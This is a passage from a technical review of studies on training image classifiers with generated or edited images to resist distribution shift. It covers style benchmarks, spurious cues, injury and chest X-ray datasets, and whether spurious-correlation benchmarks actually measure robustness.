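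On average, the edits scored about 5 points higher than PixMix, the best earlier augmentation, which blends pictures with fractals. Their lead over the best earlier method for each benchmark was 7.5 points on PACS and 5.5 on DomainNet, but only 1.6 on Office-Home and 0.5 on NICO++, where every picture is a photograph. More varied prompts, written by a language model, raised the NICO++ score to 73.7%. The edits also help a stronger network less, and with a large ConvNeXt their lead on PACS shrank to 4.5 points.

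Images generated from text alone did better than edits, so starting from a real picture seems to have hurt more than it helped. The extreme case is a classifier whose only real DomainNet pictures were doodles. It scored 6.9% on the other five styles without added images, 15.9% with edits and 48.4% with images generated from text. It can't have learned much about recognising photographs from doodles, so the improvement came from generated photographs, paintings and clip art, which approximate the test data.

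### Leaving the test style out of the prompts

The prompts named the test styles, so Yuan and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment with those styles left out. To test on sketches after training on photographs, for instance, they generated only paintings and cartoons. Average accuracy hardly changed, falling from 76.4% to 76.0%, and they concluded that a precise description of the test condition is unnecessary. The results behind this average differed greatly between training styles.

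| Style of the real training pictures | Best earlier augmentation (%) | Edits without the test style (%) | Edits with the test style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 79.6 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Cartoons | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Photographs | 58.4 | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Sketches | 59.8 | 80.6 | 73.8 |

Generating the test style helped by 1.5 to 5.4 points for three of the four training styles, but hurt by 6.8 points for sketches, for no obvious reason. The averages with and without the test style agree only because of that loss. Generating the test style helped most when the training images were photographs, which are what most people have. For photographs, edits that left out the test style did no better than an earlier method that uses no pretrained generator.

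The generated pictures did not include the test style, but they were related to it. Cartoons have outlines, as sketches do, so training on cartoon elephants partly prepares a classifier to recognise sketched ones. The experiment is good evidence of transfer between similar styles, but the result could be different for a test condition that resembles none of the generated ones.

### Background, texture and gender

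Yuan and colleagues also tested, with a smaller network, whether generated images reduce the use of three spurious cues.

| Measure | No added images | SDEdit | Text alone | Web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background gap (points, lower is better) | 12.5 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds (%) | 73.5 | 73.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Texture bias (%, lower is better) | 72.5 | 55.5 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
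| Accuracy with hair and gender link reversed (%) | 77.2 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 77.9 |

The background test comes from ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a different one. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Training on images generated from text halved this gap, but only because accuracy fell more on same-class backgrounds, from 86.0% to 75.8%, than on different-class backgrounds, where it fell by almost 4 points. The gap alone is therefore a misleading measure of improvement here.

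Yuan and colleagues got better results with inpainting, using the true outline of each object to repaint only the background. This raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 71.9% to 80.6%. These figures come from a separate comparison, in which SDEdit scored 77.7% rather than the 73.3% in the table, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

The other two improvements are more convincing. The texture test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Texture bias is the share of texture answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. As texture bias fell, accuracy on these pictures rose, from 18.8% to 35.2% with training images generated from text. In the demographic test, on a subset of CelebA, images generated from prompts for blond men and for women with other hair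 colours raised accuracy by 12.8 points when the usual link between hair colour and gender was reversed, compared with 4.8 points for the best earlier augmentation.

### Fetching real images instead of generating them

The web images in these tables come from LAION-5B, the collection that includes Stable Diffusion's training data. Yuan and colleagues retrieved them by using their prompts as search queries. Retrieval beat image editing on average, beat every generative method on Office-Home, and came within a point of text-only generation on PACS. On their project page, Yuan and colleagues call retrieval a surprisingly effective alternative. Much of the gain on new styles therefore comes from adding pictures in those styles, whatever their source, rather than from the classifier learning from one style how to handle styles in general.

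However, retrieval was nearly 10 points worse than text-only generation on DomainNet and barely helped with hair colour and gender. A generator can combine things that seldom appear together. Yuan and colleagues could not find an image of "a cup in the amazon forest", but Stable Diffusion could generate one. The generator also needs far less storage, about 8 gigabytes compared with more than 200 terabytes for the searchable collection.

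*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares synthetic and real training images more systematically. It starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a generator's output cannot contain more information about its training images than those images do. Generated data can still look better in an experiment that compares images made for the task with a general collection of real ones. Geng and colleagues therefore selected real images for the task as well, and used each kind to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

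On five recognition tasks, retrieved images always matched or beat generated ones. The largest difference was in recognising aircraft models, where 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% and the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

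To find out why, they added noise to the retrieved aircraft photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which leaves the generator's artefacts on otherwise correct pictures. Any amount of this lowered accuracy, so artefacts do some of the harm. But even heavily altered photographs were better training data than fully generated images, which often showed an aircraft with the wrong number of engines or wheels, so incorrect details do harm too.

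These tests measured ordinary accuracy, without a distribution shift. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may be most useful for combinations that are rare or missing in the upstream collection, where retrieval also helps least. Waterbirds on land are a mild case, because the web has many pictures of ducks on grass, and someone with access to such a collection could search for them before generating any.

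### Models trained only on synthetic images

If generated images covered real conditions well, a model could learn from them alone. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested this on several kinds of model in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* The clearest comparison is between two classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on 1.2 million real photographs and the other on 16 million images generated from prompts that gave only the class name.

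| Measure (%) | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 76.8 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds | 79.6 | 71.6 |
| Background gap (points) | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Share of accuracy kept in unusual settings | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Share of accuracy kept under noise, blur and similar defects | 69.7 | 49.8 |

The unusual settings come from a collection of photographs showing scenes such as an aeroplane in a forest, and the figures are for pictures that are unusual in two respects. By this measure and by the background gap, the synthetic model looks at least as robust as the real one. But both measures are relative, and its absolute accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was 8 points lower. The defects caused it much more trouble. Singh and colleagues explain that real photographs often contain noise and blur, whereas generated ones are clean.

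SynCLR, a model of the same size trained on far more images, did better. It learned visual features from 600 million generated images and kept 58.4% of its accuracy in unusual settings, compared with 54.5% for the best of three similar models trained on real images. However, Singh and colleagues fitted its final layer on real ImageNet photographs, so its training was not purely synthetic. A fairer test at this scale compares two CLIP models, one trained on 371 million generated images and the other on 400 million real ones. The model trained on generated images kept less of its accuracy both in unusual settings (54.4% against 63.1%) and on images with defects (42.6% against 66.8%).

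Training CLIP models on a mix of real and generated images removed most of these weaknesses. With 256 million images in total, a model trained on the mix kept 63% of its accuracy in unusual settings, compared with 57% for one trained only on real images and 55% for one trained only on generated images. It handled defects about as well as the model trained only on real images.

Singh and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Models trained on synthetic images were fairly well calibrated on the drawings and cartoons of ImageNet-R but poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The researchers suggest that this is because the web contains many pictures like those in ImageNet-R and few like those in ImageNet-A. Models trained on real images were also poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, though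 generally less so.

### Specialised data and easy examples

Generators have learned much less about some subjects, such as injuries, than about elephants and chairs. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied injury recognition for a robotic triage system. They had 362 images of 211 subjects, all actors in makeup or medical manikins, and four hours of work typically yielded only 8 to 16 more. They used seven generative methods to expand the training data to 2,000 images per class, and compared these methods with AugMix, which blends randomly distorted copies of each real picture. The test images showed new people and manikins in the same kinds of scene as the training images, so the experiment tests whether the methods can supply missing variety more than whether models transfer to a new condition.

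The table gives the difference from AugMix, in points, for a ResNet-50. The measure is the share of examples classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. The means weight the five tasks equally.

| Method | Severe bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits of real images | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| Edits with a generator tuned to the data | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
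| Variations on a reference image | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

The paper's main conclusion is that no method beat AugMix on all five tasks. The three methods that start from a real picture did better than AugMix on average, but each task has only about 110 test images and a single split of the data, and one result of +32.6 accounts for most of the highest mean. The advantage also disappeared on a larger set of welding images, where AugMix reached 80.5% and the five generative methods tested scored between 75.4% and 77.8%.

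This is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found, where generating images from text alone worked better than editing real ones. Stable Diffusion was trained on many sketches of elephants, so a prompt is enough to produce a useful one. For injuries or faulty welds, the real image supplies most of what the generator didn't learn in training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for another reason why even good synthetic images added so little. They showed classifiers trained on real data with AugMix about 50 convincing, correctly labelled images from each of several methods. The classifiers recognised between 11% and 45% more of these than of comparable real images. Synthetic images that resemble the real data and show the right injury thus tend to be textbook cases, with a clearly visible wound, good light and little dirt, and a classifier learns little from images it already gets right.

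Selecting the images by hand may have exaggerated the effect, since people looking for clear and correct pictures tend to choose easy ones. But *When Pretty Isn't Useful* gives similar evidence without hand selection. It measures coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby in a space of visual features, and finds that newer generators produce dense clusters that cover less of the real variety. Prompts based on detailed captions of real photographs improved accuracy, but the clusters became even more compact. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues address the problem by guiding the generator to produce images that are hard for the classifier. They also show in a simple linear model that training on the examples nearest the decision boundary can give higher accuracy with fewer samples.

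### Named, covered or neither

The next table groups these results, and two from the earlier image experiments, by how the test condition relates to the generator. Whether a generator's training data covered a condition is partly a guess, because nobody has searched that data for every case.

| Relation to the generator | Test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in a prompt | New styles, PACS and DomainNet | Yuan and colleagues | 7.5 and 5.5 points above best earlier augmentation |
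| Named in a prompt | New styles or settings, Office-Home and NICO++ | Yuan and colleagues | 1.6 and 0.5 points above best earlier augmentation |
| Not named, probably covered | PACS with test style left out | Yuan and colleagues | 7.1 points above on average, 0.9 below from photographs |
| Not named, probably covered | Drawings of ImageNet classes | Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | Up to 15% better than real photographs |
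| Not named, probably covered | Foxes and wolves in autumn or dim light | Yadav and colleagues | 12.5 points above ordinary training, level with DFR |
| Not named, probably covered | Cats and dogs with shelves | *SAGE* | 14.9 points above ordinary training |
| Not named, probably covered | Objects in unusual settings | Singh and colleagues | Same share of accuracy kept as with real photographs |
| Neither, or missing from the output | Noise, blur and compression | Yuan and colleagues | 1.6 points above ordinary training, 3.5 below PixMix |
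| Neither, or missing from the output | Noise, blur and similar defects | Singh and colleagues | 50% of accuracy kept, 70% with real photographs |
| Neither, or missing from the output | Injuries and welds | Zhang and colleagues | No consistent gain over AugMix |

The gains are smallest in the last group, but coverage is not the only difference. The injury dataset is tiny, and PixMix distorts pictures in ways that resemble the defects in the test. Coverage in the generator's training data is also not enough, since web photographs contain noise and blur but the generators seldom reproduce them. Only the experiment with the missing PACS styles kept the task the same while changing whether the generator supplied the test condition, and nobody has done the equivalent for the generator's own training data. The table omits domain randomisation because a simulator has no training data, and its coverage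 depends on what the programmer decides to vary.

Some conditions are hard to describe in a prompt, such as the differences between tissue slides from different sources, which a classifier often faces when it moves to another hospital. Yuan and colleagues tried to imitate such slides by using textual inversion to learn a new word from a few examples in the target style, but Stable Diffusion still produced unrealistic images. It also failed on wheat fields, probably because the pictures of wheat in its training data show the crop from a different angle.

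## Medical imaging studies tested on other hospitals' data

Differences between hospitals are hard to describe in a text prompt, so most medical studies use synthetic images for a narrower purpose, such as adding one disease to a chest X-ray or changing the direction from which it appears to have been taken. Some of these studies then test the classifier on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its real training data.

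### How hospitals, views and other diseases become cues

These studies mostly use the same few public collections of chest X-rays. NIH ChestX-ray14 comes from Bethesda in Maryland, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Alicante in Spain. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in about 44% of the CheXpert images and 12% of the NIH images. In a training set with equal numbers of images from each, 79% of those with an effusion would come from Stanford. Anything that identifies the hospital, such as the contrast of its scanners or the marker for the patient's left side, would then help to predict effusion. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) adds image resolution, hospital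 workflows and patients' demographics to the possible cues.

The view can also predict disease within a single hospital. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, in which the beam passes from back to front. Those too ill to stand are more often X-rayed lying down, with the beam passing from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP). Many hospitals probably share this practice, so a model that relies on the view may also do well at another hospital. Researchers have found such shared shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors.

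A less obvious cue for one disease is the presence of another. Most chest X-ray models predict a dozen or more findings at once, and sick patients often have several. Fluid in the lungs can therefore raise a model's score for a hernia. Some of these links have a medical basis. For example, heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). But their strength depends on which patients a hospital treats, and a model that relies on them may miss a finding that occurs alone.

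### Adding one finding to a chest X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to break the correlations between diseases by editing X-rays. Their program takes a chest X-ray and a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", then adds and removes noise as SDEdit does. The denoising network comes from RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, and needed no further training. A radiologist chose the noise level and guidance strength by looking at edits of five images.

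To check the edits, the researchers took 100 MIMIC-CXR scans with no recorded finding and made eight versions of each, one per finding. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 images without knowing the prompts. They judged 745 (93%) realistic. In a second test that mixed edited scans with real ones, 97% of the edited scans looked realistic.

The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the edits for cardiomegaly, oedema, effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. It appeared in only 76% of emphysema edits and 70% of lung nodule edits, so Cooke and colleagues left these two findings out of the later tests.

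The edits also added unrequested findings. Cardiomegaly appeared in 92% of the oedema edits, which makes medical sense, but also in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other findings. Oedema appeared in 46% of the cardiomegaly edits. The generator had learned that diseases occur together in the Boston data, and its images partly reproduced the correlation they were meant to break.

### A stress test of existing models

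Cooke and colleagues first used the edits to test four public models. They compared each model's predictions for a normal scan with its predictions for the edited version, and converted the scores to percentiles because the models use different scales. For instance, if adding oedema raises a model's hernia score from the 40th to the 60th percentile, the model probably treats oedema as a sign of hernia.

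In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. Ark+, a large model trained on many X-ray collections, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another large model, the pneumonia and oedema scores rose by 58 to 75 points.

Not all of these increases are errors, since the cardiomegaly score should rise if an edit enlarges the heart. Each test also compares a real scan with a partly synthetic one, so a model may react to traces of the editing. Both large models tended to detect oedema whatever finding the edit added, which could reflect a shortcut or a faint haze left by the generator. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edits may contain changes too subtle for a human reader to see. Heat maps of one model gave some support for the shortcut explanation, because they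 highlighted the added finding even when the model was predicting a different one.

### Training on real and edited scans

The researchers then trained their own model on 65,315 real NIH scans and 136,000 synthetic ones. According to their methods section, every edited training image began as a generated scan, although they describe the training data as real scans combined with edited versions of those scans. RoentGen generated 10,000 normal X-rays, and the program made 16 edits of each, two for every finding. The real scans therefore kept their original links between diseases, and only the synthetic ones showed the same chest with and without a finding.

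The unrequested findings made these images hard to label, so Cooke and colleagues used the rates from the reader study as targets. If 40% of the hernia edits showed an enlarged heart, every hernia edit received a cardiomegaly target of 0.4. This is right on average, but it gives the same target to images with and without an enlarged heart, which may make it harder for the model to learn to recognise one.

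The table shows each model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, with the baseline first and the model trained with edited images second. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline is a public model from the TorchXRayVision library, trained only on real NIH scans.

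| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.756 → 0.809 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.682 → 0.760 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.813 → 0.881 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.521 → 0.541 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.660 → 0.881 | Not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
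| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.617 → 0.606 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The new model did better in 21 of 23 comparisons. In the two exceptions, lung masses on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Outside NIH, detection improved most for hernia, probably because hernia is rare in real data and the synthetic set supplied thousands of examples.

The gains were smaller outside the NIH data. Averaged over the five findings recorded in every dataset, AUC rose by 0.067 on NIH, 0.042 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.038 on CheXpert and 0.014 on PadChest. Some external results also remained poor. On CheXpert, for example, the new model distinguished pneumonia cases from others only slightly better than chance.

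### Where the improvement could have come from

RoentGen learned from MIMIC-CXR images, so MIMIC-CXR is not an external test here. The synthetic scans also gave the new model indirect access to a second hospital's data, which the baseline did not have. Part of the gain at Stanford and Alicante may therefore come from more varied X-rays rather than from the edits. A model trained on NIH scans and unedited RoentGen images would have helped to separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

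The comparison with the baseline is also uncertain because, although both models have the same architecture, other researchers trained the baseline with their own settings and their own division of the NIH data. Its training set may have included some of the NIH test images, which would make the NIH gain look too small. But Cooke and colleagues compared training settings by testing small models on the whole NIH collection, including images they later used for testing, which would make their own NIH result look too good. They also report using 64,628 NIH scans in total, fewer than the 65,315 they list for training alone. Without a baseline retrained on the same scans with the same settings, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the synthetic images.

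Models trained on real data from more hospitals did better outside NIH. The next table gives the mean AUC over the same five findings.

| Model | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, NIH only | 0.805 | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.798 |
| Trained with RoentMod edits | 0.872 | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.812 |
| TorchXRayVision, all collections | 0.820 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.849 |
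| ElixrB | 0.801 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.850 |
| Ark+ | 0.877 | 0.793 | 0.833 | 0.909 |

Some of these models had probably trained on scans from the hospitals in the test, so the comparison doesn't show that they perform better on scans from hospitals they hadn't trained on. But it suggests that a developer who can obtain real scans from more hospitals should do that first. Cooke and colleagues suspect that adding edited images to this larger collection would help further, but they have not tested this.

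The new model passed most of the stress test that the public models had failed, although it still overpredicted pneumonia when a mass was present and cardiomegaly when oedema was present. It also underpredicted findings that occurred together, because each edit had added only one requested finding and the model learned that one finding makes others less likely. In a hospital, the model could miss pneumonia in a patient with an effusion. Edits that add two or three findings at once might correct the problem.

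The stress test is also weak evidence about the new model, because RoentMod made both the test edits and the training edits. The model may have learned to recognise how RoentMod draws an effusion and to ignore the other changes that come with it. The AUCs on real scans don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that training with the edits helped.

Even those AUCs cover only some of each hospital's scans. Cooke and colleagues used only PA scans of adults from CheXpert, 29,453 of 224,316 images, which leaves out many of the patients too ill to stand. Because these scans all share one view, the test can't show whether the model relies on the view. Programs extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and not every collection used the same program, so a low external AUC may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as pneumonia.

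### Gains from copies that keep every correlation

Synthetic images can improve a model's performance on other hospitals' scans without breaking any correlation in the training data. Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, trained a diffusion model on 72,053 CheXpert scans and generated up to ten new images for each. Every new image had the same findings, age, sex and race as its original, so the correlations between them did not change. Adding these images to the real training data raised AUC by up to 0.02, both on other CheXpert patients and on scans from other hospitals, including a test set of 270,384 scans from Emory University in Atlanta.

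The reported p-values, all below 0.01, are weaker evidence than they look because Khosravi and colleagues resampled the test results 1,000 times and compared models with a t-test, a method that can make almost any difference appear significant. The consistent rise across hospitals is more convincing.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier on real MIMIC-CXR scans, then added synthetic images from the generator trained on CheXpert. AUC on the CheXpert test set rose from 0.76 to 0.80. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans can thus learn from synthetic images what another hospital's scans look like. This may also explain why RoentGen's images improved the NIH model's results on MIMIC-CXR in the RoentMod study.

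Researchers can also use generators to add images of underrepresented patients. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues generated chest X-rays, skin images and microscope images of tissue (histopathology) with chosen attributes. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) cites this work as evidence that synthetic data can improve both overall performance and fairness between groups of patients.

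*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a systematic review of diagnostic imaging, found that adding synthetic images to real ones modestly improved classification, but that training on synthetic images alone had little value. It calls for rigorous external validation before clinical use.

### Flipping the view

Editing an image to change the view instead of the disease does not change its label. Xing and colleagues built a generator for such edits using flow matching, a method related to diffusion. During training, the program mixes a compressed image z₀ with random noise z₁ to give z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁, and a network learns the direction from image to noise, z₁ − z₀. Following the learned directions turns an image into noise, and following them in reverse turns noise into an image.

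The network also receives the patient's recorded attributes a, namely view, sex, age and effusion. To edit a scan x, the program computes

u = T⁻¹(E(x), a) and x̃ = D(T(u, ã))

E and D are the encoder and decoder that compress and restore the image, T is the path from noise to image, and ã is the list of attributes with the view changed. The noise u should hold everything about the scan that the attributes don't determine, such as the shape of the ribs. Reusing u with a different view should therefore produce an image of the same patient from the other side.

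The generator was much better at changing the view than the disease. A separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the flipped images. When the generator added or removed an effusion instead, six public classifiers detected the change in only 32% to 47% of cases. Flipping the view can also remove an effusion by accident. Another classifier, itself imperfect, detected the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the flipped images.

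Xing and colleagues then created biased training sets from NIH scans. In the most biased set, 81% of the PA scans showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP scans. This reverses the usual clinical pattern, in which sicker patients have AP scans, but tests the same kind of shortcut. They trained classifiers on these sets and measured how often switching a scan's view between PA and AP changed the prediction. This rate rose from 11% to 47% as the bias increased over ten levels, while harmless changes such as slight rotations had a small and steady effect.

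In a second experiment, they tried to correct the bias by adding flipped scans to the training data. For comparison, they duplicated scans from the rare combinations of view and effusion, or applied ordinary augmentation such as cropping and rotation. All three methods doubled the size of the training set. The table gives the results for the strongest bias.

| Training data | Share of predictions changed by flipping | AUC on real scans | AUC on flipped scans |
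|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scans only | 0.593 ± 0.197 | 0.703 ± 0.036 | 0.531 ± 0.039 |
| With duplicated rare scans | 0.468 ± 0.092 | 0.734 ± 0.024 | 0.581 ± 0.024 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 0.655 ± 0.062 | 0.714 ± 0.021 | 0.528 ± 0.034 |
| With flipped scans | 0.115 ± 0.020 | 0.712 ± 0.042 | 0.683 ± 0.027 |

Adding flipped scans cut the rate of changed predictions from 0.593 to 0.115, far more than the other methods did. The starting figure is uncertain, since it was 0.47 at the same bias in the first experiment, but the reduction is large either way. Xing and colleagues also used different versions of their generator for training and testing, so the classifier could not do well on the test just by learning patterns specific to one version. This is only a partial safeguard, because the two versions are closely related.

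But the classifier's AUC on real scans rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, and duplicating rare scans did slightly better. In the most biased training set, a rule that used only the view would reach an AUC of about 0.96. A classifier that relied on the view scored only 0.703 on the test scans, so the link between view and effusion must have been much weaker there. Giving up the shortcut should therefore have helped, and the test set doesn't explain the small gain. The classifier seems to have learned from the flipped scans to ignore the view, but not much more about effusions, perhaps because flipping removed the effusion from some scans.

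The classifiers were trained and tested only on NIH data, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work at another hospital. The generator had also learned from a much larger set of NIH scans without the imposed bias. A hospital whose whole archive has the bias would not have that advantage.

*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) uses a related edit that makes a scan look as if it came from a different scanner. During training, it pairs each scan with its edited version, much as Yadav and colleagues paired two pictures of the same bird. On five datasets of chest X-rays and mammograms, this worked better than pairing ordinary augmentations, including on data from outside the training source.

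### What else should change with the edit

Removing an effusion from an X-ray should also make the lungs expand, because the fluid no longer compresses them, but it should not make the patient younger. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three ways of deciding what else an edit should change. A deterministic edit changes the chosen attribute and holds all the others fixed. An undirected edit also changes whatever is statistically associated with that attribute. A causal edit changes the attribute and only its effects, according to a graph that the researchers supply. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the deterministic approach as the most common for standard generative models, and note that many medical images called "counterfactual" have no explicit causal basis.

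In their graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. When they changed the effusion in CheXpert scans, undirected edits shifted the patient's apparent age by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 for causal edits and 3.5 for deterministic ones. Undirected edits tend to produce scans of young healthy patients and old sick ones, which strengthens the link between age and disease. But causal edits depend on the right graph. In a test with coloured digits, reversing the graph's arrows made the causal method about as bad as the worse of the other two.

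To test the effect on classifiers, Ibrahim and colleagues sampled CheXpert so that effusion was linked to sex, then added one synthetic image per real one with the link reversed. With 95% of the men healthy and 95% of the women ill, and every scan fully labelled, AUC on unbiased CheXpert scans was 81.8% without synthetic images. Adding synthetic images raised it to 82.6% with deterministic edits, 84.0% with undirected edits and 84.3% with causal edits. When the link was perfect, AUC was 50.3% without synthetic images, and no method raised it above 53%. The generators had been trained on the same biased scans, which included no healthy women and no men with an effusion.

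They also trained classifiers on biased CheXpert data, in which only 10% of the scans had labels, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The age gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst of five age groups. "New" images come from the generator alone, while "edited" ones start from a real scan.

| Synthetic images added | AUC on MIMIC-CXR | Age gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.087 |
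| New, deterministic | 0.892 | 0.055 |
| New, undirected | 0.890 | 0.070 |
| New, causal | 0.892 | 0.052 |
| Edited, deterministic | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Edited, undirected | 0.894 | 0.077 |
| Edited, causal | 0.897 | 0.067 |

Every kind of synthetic image helped at the other hospital, raising AUC by between 0.017 and 0.024. Khosravi and colleagues achieved about the same gain with copies that left every correlation in place. The kind of image used hardly affected AUC but made more difference to the age gap, which undirected generation reduced least. The gap between the sexes, which the synthetic images were meant to address, was already small and fell only from 0.021 to about 0.019.

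## Studies of whether the benchmarks measure robustness

In the chest X-ray studies, synthetic copies that kept every correlation in the training data improved results at other hospitals about as much as edits designed to break a correlation. A better score on shifted data therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a cue. Several groups have studied the test sets to find out what such scores measure.

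### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Two benchmarks for spurious correlations should roughly agree on which training methods are best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked this with published scores for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a library that runs the same methods on many datasets. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with that on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++. DFR, which refits the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++.

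Scores varied about as much on Waterbirds (standard deviation 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8 points), so the disagreement between the two doesn't arise because every method does equally well on one of them. Chance may explain part of it. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++, which are 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. Three runs on a worst group of 15 pictures would give such figures. If that is how they arose, the best method gave only two more right answers than GroupDRO over all three runs, and much of the NICO++ ranking is luck.

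The name NICO++ also covers several different tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) built the collection in *NICO++* to test models in settings absent from their training data, and Yuan and colleagues used it in this way. Bell and colleagues instead treat its six settings as values of a spurious attribute and report accuracy on the worst group. Yadav and colleagues used only its foxes and wolves, on which DFR did as well as their own method. The name MetaShift is just as ambiguous. In Bell and colleagues' version, the attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, whereas in *SAGE* and the other image experiments every test animal appears with a shelf.

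### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark. An ordinarily trained network must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different worst-group scores, and the benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar problem. They measure the first by the standard deviation of the ordinary network's scores across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group scores across methods.

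To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they measure how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ]

X_WG and Y_WG are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary network, and M_RW is the same network trained with reweighting. K is large if reweighting makes the network much more confident in the right answers for the worst group. The published values are too small to be totals over hundreds of images, so they are presumably averages per image. If the ordinary network gives a waterbird on land a 20% probability of being a waterbird and the reweighted one gives it 75%, K is log 3.75, or 1.32, the published value for Waterbirds.

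K depends on how often the cue and the label occur together and on how easily a network can learn each of them. K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds. Mutual information, a common measure of the link between label and attribute, stays the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the images.

For each pair of benchmarks, they then compared how well the two agreed with how much they differed in K. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the last column of the table shows how steeply it falls for each benchmark. Citybirds is their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. Animals or plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, but the region is too hard to recognise to serve as a cue. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the attribute is the group that a comment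 mentions.

| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups (points) | Spread over methods (points) | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
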